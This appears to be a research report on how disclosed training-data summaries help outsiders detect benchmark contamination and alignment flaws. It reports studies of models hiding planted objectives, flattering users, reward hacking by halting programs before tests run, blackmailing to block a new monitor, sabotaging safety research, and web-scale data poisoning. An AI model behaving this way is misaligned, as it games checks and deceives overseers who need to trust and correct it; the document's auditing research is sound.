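5. A statistical test determines whether the 50 differences are, on average, further above zero than chance would explain.

Oren and colleagues tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had deliberately trained on ten test sets. Their method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable when a test set appeared about four times. The method can't detect paraphrases, and it doesn't work if the questions have a natural order.

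*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same test to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions used to check whether models refuse them. None of the eight models gave a significant result. This is some evidence against repeated exact copies of AdvBench in the training data, but the models could still have trained on a single copy or on reworded instructions.

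Other outside tests have proved unreliable. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) evaluated three methods on 25 models whose developers had disclosed enough about the training data for the researchers to know the right answers. Counting inconclusive results as failures, 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. One method wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions for two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. This method compares suspect text with text that the model has definitely not seen, and a difference in style or difficulty between the two may have caused the false result. The researchers did not evaluate the shuffling test, but they concluded that statistical methods can't yet replace disclosure of where training data came from.

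Commercial models are even harder to test, because their providers increasingly withhold token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, devised a test that needs only the model's next token. They asked a model to continue a document, first without any other documents and then after showing it similar ones. The extra documents usually help with unfamiliar text but can disrupt the model's recall of text it has memorised. Across 11 older open models, given one dataset that a model had trained on and one that it hadn't, the test would pick out the first about 95% of the time.

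The test worked much less well on five commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, which made their results unusable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the test didn't clearly separate text they had probably seen from text written in 2026. This was partly because the developers of the newest of these models hadn't specified when their training data ended, so Lau and colleagues couldn't be sure that the 2026 text was new to those models. A completed EU template would have supplied that date but would not have fixed the other problems.

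### Comparing scores on old and new questions

The cut-off, the date when data collection ended, is more useful for a simpler check. An auditor compares a model's score on questions published before the cut-off with its score on similar questions published afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recount an early example that used problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. OpenAI had reported no contamination in GPT-4, but the model solved all ten pre-2021 problems it was tested on and none of the more recent ones.

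Suppose a provider's summary lists January 2026 as the latest month of data collection, and a benchmark publishes 50 new questions every month. An auditor tests the model on questions from the six months on either side of the cut-off. The newer questions might be harder, so the auditor also tests an older model whose data ended in June 2025, before any of the questions appeared.

| Questions published | Model with data up to January 2026 | Model with data up to June 2025 |
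|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 156 of 300 (52%) |
| February to July 2026 | 180 of 300 (60%) | 147 of 300 (49%) |
| Difference | 20 points | 3 points |

The older model's results suggest that the newer questions are slightly harder, which accounts for about three points of the drop. The other 17 points are good evidence of contamination, although they don't show which questions the model had seen or where.

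If the provider has not published the cut-off date and the auditor guesses October 2025, the auditor would count the questions from November to January as new, although the model may have trained on them. The average score on "new" questions would rise from 60% to 67%, and the apparent drop would shrink from 20 points to 13. A smaller benchmark might then show no clear drop. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends that auditors record the time between a benchmark's release and a model's cut-off.

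This is the clearest way a training-data summary can help detect contamination. The check is weaker when the date covers only "some data", as in Anthropic's summaries, because an auditor can't be sure that questions from after that date are new to the model.

The check also needs questions that the model could not have seen in training. Xiao and Cheng examined data on 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions. Benchmarks such as LiveBench avoid this problem by regularly adding new questions, but replacing questions costs money and makes it harder to track progress over several years. A question published after the cut-off may also be based on material that appeared online years earlier, so the relevant date is when its content first appeared.

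### What developers report about overlap

Developers have the training text, so they could search it for test questions and publish the results. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the main models of 30 developers in 2024 and found that nine provided enough information about the overlap between training and test data. Four of the nine had released their training data, and the other five had published how they measured the overlap and what they found. The remaining 21 had published benchmark scores without enough of this information.

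Zhang and colleagues set modest requirements. They did not judge the quality of a developer's method, and they counted GPT-4 among the nine even though they also used it as an example of a misleading score. Developers searched for strings of different lengths and used different rules for flagging a question, so readers couldn't compare their figures.

More recent assessments report worse results. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines developers' disclosures in 41 entries covering language model releases and gives none of them credit for reporting overlap between training and test data. But its standard is stricter. Llama 3.1, which met the requirements in 2024, fell short because Meta had not reported overlap for every benchmark it used. The change from nine in 30 to none in 41 therefore doesn't show that developers have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*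 (Wan, 2025) also identifies overlap reporting as a weakness among major developers.

Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires developers to state whether they searched their training data for benchmark questions or what they found. A developer could report this in a few lines for each benchmark score it advertises, without identifying any data source. Outsiders would still have to trust the report, but they could compare it with the model's scores on new or reworded questions.

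### How OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and other leading developers widely adopted it. Each task comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source projects, and the model must write a fix that passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

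OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly call for. OpenAI read the model's private reasoning and saw that it had recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

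OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out details that could only have come from training. All three reproduced parts of some task descriptions or official solutions. Gemini produced details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

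The published examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many or how much the scores were inflated. Contamination was only one of OpenAI's reasons for dropping the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too.

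No training-data summary contributed to this discovery. OpenAI had not yet published one for GPT-5.2, and investigators would have learned little from a summary that mentioned public code, since many developers train on the projects from which the tasks came. OpenAI does not mention searching its own training data either. It questioned the models, as outsiders can, but it also relied on access to GPT-5.2's reasoning, which outsiders don't have.

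But some of that questioning depended on prefill, a feature that lets a user write the start of the model's answer. OpenAI used it to get Claude and Gemini to quote the solutions, and Lau and colleagues needed it for their test. Some providers have since withdrawn it from their newer models.

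## Could disclosed training data reveal alignment flaws?

An auditor who suspects contamination can search the training data for known test questions. Alignment flaws are harder to look for, because the auditor may not know what the training taught the model or what the examples that taught it look like. Anyone who reads the data can spot some of these flaws. Others are easy to misjudge, leave nothing in the data for a reader to notice, or come from the scoring in reinforcement learning.

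An auditor's findings also depend on how much the developer discloses. The EU summary gives the least detail. An itemised list would name every dataset, every model that generated synthetic data and every set of reinforcement-learning tasks, with their sizes. With full access, the auditor could read the data itself. Researchers have mostly tested auditors with full access or none, so we can only infer what an itemised list would achieve.

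### Behaviours that a reader could spot

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the way training scores answers, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

Three of the four teams in the exercise succeeded, which shows that auditors can uncover a hidden objective but not how much the training data helped them. The exercise covered only one model and one objective, and teams differ in skill and luck as well as in what they can examine. The objective may also have been unusually easy to read about, since real training data seldom includes explanations of its own faults. Sheshadri and colleagues say the exercise inspired one of their methods, which trains a model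 on invented documents that describe its behaviour in plain words.

To isolate the effect of the data, researchers need to run many audits in which only the auditor's access changes. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) came close to this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They fine-tuned eight models on data designed to make them harmful and five on harmless data. OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 then audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, giving it a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. The table shows how often the agent flagged the harmful models, depending on how many false alarms about harmless models the researchers would accept.

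| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The training data, questions and a safety test it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
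| All the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An auditor with only the training data did far better than one that could only question the model, in every column of the results. Letting the auditor with the data question the model as well did not help. The large improvement came when the auditor could rewrite a safety test to match what it had read, for example by adding an odd phrase that kept appearing in the training examples. The data was therefore most useful for working out what to test.

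The exact percentages are less reliable than this pattern. There were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. Allowing that one false alarm raised the result for the full set of tools from 6.2% to 56.2%.

The auditor's job was also fairly easy in some respects, because it knew which data to examine and could compare the model with the original version. Even so, it struggled to find the ten examples responsible for the harm in one 1,000-example dataset until a second AI model summarised the whole file. A leading developer's training data is vastly larger, but an average audit using the data and questions cost about $1, so an auditor could afford to read much more.

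Sheshadri and colleagues tested what auditors can do without the data. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they used two methods to plant it and two to train the model not to admit to it. An AI investigator examined each version with 13 sets of tools and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

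The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity generally helped less. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% for the models hardest to audit. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because this investigator knew there was something hidden in every model.

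Some of the best tools worked by getting the model to produce text resembling its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, so the investigator used a tool that makes a model write the user's messages as well as its own. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how it had been planted. One version had been trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Anyone who could read them would probably have noticed the pattern quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the training data along with the models, so other researchers could test this.

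Full access can also help explain flaws that nobody planted. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, and it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." They suspected that models learn accidental patterns from post-training data. For example, if questions in a certain format usually come with a correction, a model may learn to correct anyone who uses that format.

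Murray and colleagues wrote a program that searched for prompts likely to make a model wrongly contradict the user. It selected 75 prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5 made this mistake on 52% of its prompts, and Tülu 3, an open model, on 85%. Ordinary users would see far fewer mistakes, because the program looked for prompts that caused them. Tülu 3's developers have released all its training data, so the researchers could trace several of its odd behaviours to particular groups of examples. They then checked some of these explanations by changing the data and retraining. They also found odd behaviours in the commercial models, but could not identify the causes.

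### Data that looks more harmless than it is

An auditor can read the training examples that cause a flaw and still underestimate their effect on a model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming requests and answers. The code in the answers contained security holes that the answers did not mention. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open Qwen models. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because narrow training produces broad misbehaviour.

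Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither dataset caused the problem. A developer could describe all three datasets as "coding examples", and even "examples of insecure code" would fit both the harmful dataset and the educational one. The EU template is no more specific. Developers list the types of content in their training data, and one suggested example is "source code".

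A security expert with full access could find the flaws in the code, but would find it harder to predict the wider effect of training on it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have since caused emergent misalignment with incorrect advice, with reinforcement learning, and even with harmless or unrelated data. An auditor who looked only for obviously bad examples would miss some of these cases.

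The same kind of data can also affect models differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. Developers could usually avoid it by stopping training earlier, with little loss of skill at the task. But in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. These models had seen different pre-training text about AI, and some had behaved better than others before fine-tuning. An auditor would therefore need to know which model a developer trained and for how long, as well as what was in the data.

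Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well a reader of training data can predict the outcome of training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 varied small datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. AI forecasters received a description of the model and 100 examples from the dataset, then estimated the probability that each kind of misbehaviour would clearly increase.

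The researchers scored the forecasts by how often they gave a higher probability to a case in which misbehaviour increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they simply read the material and answered.

A system built for the task scored 0.80. It used an AI agent to search the whole dataset and rate how strongly and broadly the examples encouraged misbehaviour. A statistical formula then combined these ratings with the model's behaviour before fine-tuning and the results of earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or kind of misbehaviour. This supports disclosing data, provided the auditor has a good method for interpreting it.

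Even the best system would raise many false alarms. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set in which half the cases were harmful, but only about 22% of cases in the original set were harmful. If the system is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, then in every 100 cases from the original set it would correctly flag about 15 of the 22 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 24 of the 78 harmless ones, so roughly six in ten of its warnings would be wrong. The system might also do worse on a commercial model's full training data, because the study used fine-tuning datasets of only about 1,000 examples each and did not cover reinforcement learning.

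### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In another 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues passed a trait from one model to another through data that seemed unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design. The first model, called the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on these numbers. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes replies, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

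Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It worked with GPT-4o, models in the GPT-4.1 family and a small Qwen model. The same method can pass on misalignment as well as harmless traits such as a love of cats. Egler and colleagues audited eight harmful models, one of which had learned from numbers generated by a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code. Their auditor detected this model less often than any of the others, even with all the tools. When it did flag the model, it was often because some wording in the prompts looked suspicious, not because it had found anything in the numbers.

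The usual explanation assumes that the teacher and student share a base model, and so start from the same parameters. If training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount d, its outputs change by approximately Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. If the student then trains to match the teacher's outputs by minimizing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The dot product of this step and d is proportional to |Jd|², which is never negative. By imitating the numbers, the student therefore tends to move in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, so the argument no longer guarantees this.

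Most experiments with numbers support the importance of a shared base model, although transfer can occur without one:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two students on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A student with the same base model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student based on Llama did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.
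- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, in either direction.
- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs. With the same base model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among these was 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

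Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers made a student model with the same base model better at counting letters, but did not clearly improve a student with a different base model.

But using a different base model does not reliably prevent preferences from passing between models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a study in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. An auditor with all of the training text would have seen only the student's own writing, which the researchers had screened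 for references to bears.

For this kind of flaw, disclosing which model was the teacher could therefore be more useful than describing the data. A description such as "number sequences" or "general questions and answers" would not warn anyone. An auditor who knows the teacher can test it for unwanted behaviour, find out whether it shares a base model with the student, and revisit the question if someone later discovers a fault in the teacher.

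The EU template requires a provider to name the teacher model and link to any summary of its training data only if the teacher is on the market. But a developer's new product may be more likely to share a base model with the developer's internal models than with a competitor's, so the template may reveal least about the teachers that pose the greatest risk of subliminal learning.

Auditors would sometimes need to know the teacher's instructions as well as its name. In the cat experiment, the teacher was an ordinary model with an unusual instruction, so an auditor who tested the model without that instruction would find nothing wrong. The template does not require providers to disclose the instructions they used to generate synthetic data.

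Statistical methods may find traces that a human reader would miss. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training data with random ones that kept about the same frequencies as the teacher's output but not the order. In one family of models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, so the frequencies must have carried much of the signal. An auditor might notice unusual frequencies by comparing the data with the same model's normal output, but would still have to work out what they meant.

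*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions earlier work that recovered a teacher's trait from its data by searching for prompts that explained the data. It also presents a way to identify the trait from changes in the student's parameters, without the training data. These methods are promising, but neither would work with only a training-data summary.

### Flaws in what training rewards

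Reinforcement learning can teach a model to misbehave through tasks that look ordinary. The usual cause is reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) created such a situation with 103 programming problems from a public benchmark. They changed the tests to require wrong answers, so a correct program would fail. Llama 3.3 70B could still pass by cheating, for instance by writing a program that stopped before the tests ran, and its instructions included hints about such tricks. It learned to cheat almost every time. It also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported a similar effect in 2025, when models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research.

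When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in the tests, training on the same problems did not make the model more misaligned, so the problems themselves were not the cause. When they left the loopholes open but told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", it still cheated but showed little wider misalignment. (Another team that tried such instructions found no benefit, so the instructions may not work reliably.) An itemised list of the training problems would look the same in both of these cases and in the original training.

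Reading the data could even mislead an auditor. In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then expressed this view when questioned. They had hoped this would stop cheating from leading to other misbehaviour, but the model became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on their combined measure across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. An auditor who read the documents or asked the model about cheating might have predicted the opposite.

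Full access would be more useful if it included the model's answers during training and their scores. An auditor could then see programs that stopped early and still received full marks. However, developers may not keep this material. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used newly generated answers for part of its analysis because the training logs contained only hashes of the originals.

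Nautiyal tested whether software could identify the answers that had taught a model a particular behaviour. The experiment trained a small Qwen model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT", by giving it a bonus for including "QZXBT" in some of its answers. An earlier version of the experiment had clearly shown that the answers that earned the bonus helped cause the behaviour. Removing them and retraining weakened it in all three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

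Standard methods still could not reliably trace the behaviour to the training examples that caused it. In two of the three runs, ranking the training steps by the size of their updates worked at least as well as the best method designed to look for the behaviour. This was a small study of one model, and better methods may succeed. But an auditor who could read the scoring rule would have noticed the bonus for "QZXBT" immediately.

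Reward hacking can also begin in ordinary fine-tuning data. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a model could learn to cheat if 1% of the examples it copied from another model showed cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened this behavior and spread it to other kinds of task. An auditor who read 100 random examples from such a dataset would have a 37% chance of seeing no cheating (0.99^100).

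The EU template only partly covers the data used in reinforcement learning. It has places for feedback from AI models and from people, but many programming tasks use neither, because software runs the tests and calculates the score. A provider might mention such tasks in its general description of other data, but the template has no field for the scoring rule. The European Commission says it deliberately protected "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

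The confidential technical documentation must state what the provider designed the model to optimise, but even a truthful statement might not reveal the flaw. Jose and Stastny could have written that they rewarded programs for passing tests, which sounds reasonable. A program could pass the tests without solving the problem, though, and an auditor would need to examine the tests to discover this.

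### What more disclosure would reveal

The table compares what an auditor could learn about each kind of flaw. Full access here includes the model's answers and scores from reinforcement learning, if the developer kept them, but not the software that calculated the scores.

| Kind of flaw | Present EU summary | Itemised list | Full access to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour that the examples demonstrate | The general type of data | Which datasets to examine, if they are public | Often the behaviour itself, or the pattern that caused it |
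| Emergent misalignment | A broad label, such as "source code" | Perhaps a dataset with a suspicious name | The harmful examples, but only a rough idea of their effect |
| Subliminal learning | The teacher's name, if it is on the market | The name of every teacher, including unreleased ones | Little that a reader would notice, though statistical tests might help |
| Flawed rewards | Perhaps a general mention of the tasks | The names of the tasks, but not the loopholes | Cheating that received high scores, but not always the rule that allowed it |

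An itemised list would be most useful for subliminal learning, because if it names a released teacher model, outsiders can test that model. If the teacher is unreleased, they would need the developer to give them access. In the other cases, a list would mainly help auditors decide which data to request, and they could read that data without the developer's cooperation only if it was public.

As with planted documents, if researchers found a loophole in a widely used set of programming tasks, they could also use a list of disclosed training data to identify which models to test for related misbehaviour.

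## What would let outsiders find what a summary leaves out?

Thiel found illegal images by searching a dataset, Carlisle found invented patients by opening spreadsheets, and a specialist at BMJ Open got fuller papers by asking authors for missing information. Similar measures could make up for some of what training-data summaries leave out. The table compares four such measures.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Best objection |
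|---|---|---|---|
| An official returns deficient summaries | Summaries are missing, incomplete or vague | A few officials' time | The official can't tell whether a full answer is true |
| The form asks for more specific facts | A complete summary may omit what an auditor needs | Lost secrets and more lawsuits | Developers gain a stronger motive to leave things out |
| Outsiders search private data, or check a proof of training | Nobody outside can confirm that a summary is true | Engineering work and, for proofs, a great deal of computing | Searches find only what someone thinks to look for |
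| Auditors work inside the company | People with the skill to check lack access | Months of expert work per company | The company picks the auditor and limits what the public learns |

### Returning deficient summaries

The AI Office has far more power than a journal editor. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. A provider that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined. If the answers aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, appoint independent experts and ask for access to source code. It can also require a provider to fix a breach or withdraw the model from the market under Article 93.

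As far as the public knows, the European Commission had used only the mildest of these powers over training data by early December 2026. It sent developers requests for information in August.

Checking the summaries would not take many people. The specialist at BMJ Open needed 87 minutes to check eight items and write his requests. At that speed, one official could check the eight most important fields in all 80 summaries on the AI Accountability Lab's list in 116 hours, or about three working weeks. Checking all 242 of the lab's questions would take about 44 hours per summary and 3,500 hours in total, or roughly two years' work for one person.

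The work might go faster than this. Many of the lab's questions are simple, such as whether the provider gave a contact address, whereas the specialist had to judge whether authors had described their methods adequately. Developers also reuse text, so an official who had read one of OpenAI's summaries could check the next one quickly. But Blankvoort and colleagues found that providers filled in the form so differently that scoring was laborious. Updated summaries would also need checking, and a company's lawyers may argue for longer than a scientist who wants to publish a paper.

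A better form would reduce the work of finding omissions. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest structured fields for the document's version and date, a link to the base model's summary or a reason for its absence, and an online form that guides providers through the answers. Such a form could reject the answer "Common Crawl" until the provider specified a version. The researchers also recommend testing the fields with their intended users.

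An official who has only the summary can notice that a list of domains is missing but can't tell whether a list is false. A dishonest provider could invent details if asked for more. The AI Office could catch some false answers by requesting the confidential technical documentation, or a crawler's own records, and comparing them with the public form. The Commission has said it won't check whether providers used particular works, so it may not make these comparisons.

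### Asking for more specific facts

Four additions to the template would be especially useful to auditors:

- The exact version of every public dataset, including small ones. If someone found planted text in one month's Common Crawl snapshot, others could then look up which models might have trained on it.
- Every domain that the provider scraped. Two million domain names would fit in a file of about 40 megabytes, and the owner of a small forum could search it in seconds.
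- Every model that generated synthetic data, even if it is unreleased, along with the instructions it received.
- The share of each advertised benchmark's questions that the provider found in its training data, and how it searched for them.

Most of this should take little work to compile, because providers already have to document their data sources for the authorities. Developers object mainly to publishing it.

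Developers most often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and xAI told a court that developers compete by finding data their rivals lack. The objection is strong for a list of domains if the developer has found a rich source that others overlooked, and stronger for the proportions in which a developer mixes its data, which take expensive experiments to work out. It is much weaker for which version of a free archive the developer used, and a figure for benchmark overlap reveals no source. A developer could give an unreleased model a code name in public and identify it to the AI Office in confidence.

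Copyright liability gives developers a motive to leave sources out of their summaries. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer that names such a library gives its opponents evidence. The EU wrote the rule partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so providing this evidence serves the rule's purpose, but the developer still has a motive to omit the library. More specific questions could therefore make summaries less truthful unless someone can check the answers.

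The third objection is that attackers could use the lists. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that some web addresses in public image datasets pointed to expired domains, which anyone could buy and fill with new content. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. A published list of domains might help attackers do the same to a developer's next crawl. Developers could reduce the risk by checking whether a domain has changed owners before crawling it again, or by publishing the list after a delay. Attackers already know that most developers use Common Crawl, so keeping secret which version a developer used provides very little protection.

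### Searching data that stays private

A developer can let outsiders search its data without giving them a copy. To check for known abuse images, a child-protection body could compare its hashes with the developer's. If neither side wants to hand over its list, they can use private set intersection to find the matches without exchanging lists.

The developer converts each hash into a number h and raises it to a secret power a, and the child-protection body does the same with its own hashes and a secret power b. They use a kind of arithmetic that makes it practically impossible to recover h from the result. They then exchange results, and each applies its own secret power to what it has received. An image on both lists produces (hᵃ)ᵇ on one side and (hᵇ)ᵃ on the other, which are equal, so it shows up as a match while the other hashes remain hidden. Companies already use this technique to compare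 customer lists. In its basic form it finds only identical hashes, so it would miss altered images.

For text, a developer could offer a search box that reports how many times a phrase occurs in the training data. Auditors could search for benchmark questions, and authors could search for sentences from their books. But unrestricted searches would gradually leak the data. Someone who knows eight consecutive words of a document could try likely ninth words until one matched, then repeat the process to reconstruct the whole text. Developers could prevent this by limiting the number of searches or admitting only approved users.

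American courts have already made something similar happen. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on computers it controlled. The publishers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching that month, and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their work. The arrangement shows that a leading developer can open its data to opponents without publishing it, but that outsiders then depend heavily on the company that runs the computers.

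Searching a developer's training data can help outsiders find known images, benchmark questions and published books. It would not reveal newly written text that an attacker had planted, or a loophole in a scoring program, because outsiders would not know what to search for. The developer could also give them a cleaned copy of its data to search, and they could not tell that the model had been trained on something else.

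### Proving which data produced a model

Cryptographers and AI researchers have proposed ways to prove that a particular dataset produced a particular model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe one in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer computes a hash of the training data and records it where it can't later change it. It also commits to the random numbers that set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.
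2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the parameters at that moment.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints. The verifier confirms that the data matches the recorded hash.
4. The verifier picks some stretches of training at random and repeats them, starting from one checkpoint and checking that the result closely matches the next. Small differences are normal, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently.
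5. For the remaining stretches, the verifier uses a cheaper test. A model is usually a little better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the text that the developer says it used last, the developer probably used something else.

Step 1 would be useful even without the others. It would cost almost nothing and, like a trial register in medicine, would give outsiders a record made before anyone knew the results. If a developer removed an embarrassing dataset before showing its data to a court or an auditor, the hash would no longer match the recorded one.

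The full scheme is better at exposing large lies than small ones. Suppose a developer divides its training into 1,000 stretches and gives false data for ten of them. A verifier who repeats 50 stretches at random has about a 40% chance of repeating at least one of the ten. If the developer hid 250 planted documents in a single stretch, the chance of repeating that stretch would be only 5%, and 250 documents would probably be too few to affect the cheaper test. Repeating 50 stretches would cost 5% as much as the original run, or $5 million if that run cost $100 million.

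The verifier must also see the data, so a developer would have to trust the verifier with its secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this, because they let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. But they take an enormous amount of computing. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and leading language models are many thousands of times larger.

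Choi and colleagues also ran their experiments on small language models. Neither method had been demonstrated anywhere near the scale of a leading model when it was published, though both may have become faster since. A regulator could ask for recorded hashes now, but proofs of a whole training run are still at the research stage.

### What auditors can learn from the inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. Nobody can try every possible question, so good answers can't rule out a hidden trigger for bad behavior. Auditors who can examine the model's parameters and internal activity can search for failures more systematically, and those who can fine-tune it may uncover abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors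 to see training data, code, internal documents and the developer's own test results, which help them decide where to look and trace a fault to its cause.

Later experiments support the argument about training data more clearly than the argument about looking inside the model. Reading the training data helped Egler's auditing agent a great deal. In AuditBench, tools for inspecting a model's internal activity were among the less useful ones.

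Auditors could leak a valuable model, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run tests on the developer's computers, having them do the most sensitive work in secure rooms at the company, and binding them with confidentiality agreements.

The fullest public record of such access comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its work with Anthropic has covered the risks of the company's models and the speed of the company's research, but has not included a search for faults in training data. Even so, it shows how a company's public account can differ from what an auditor sees.

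In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. METR, which had access to non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review that took them into account. The review led Anthropic to revise a safety claim, but not to change a model.

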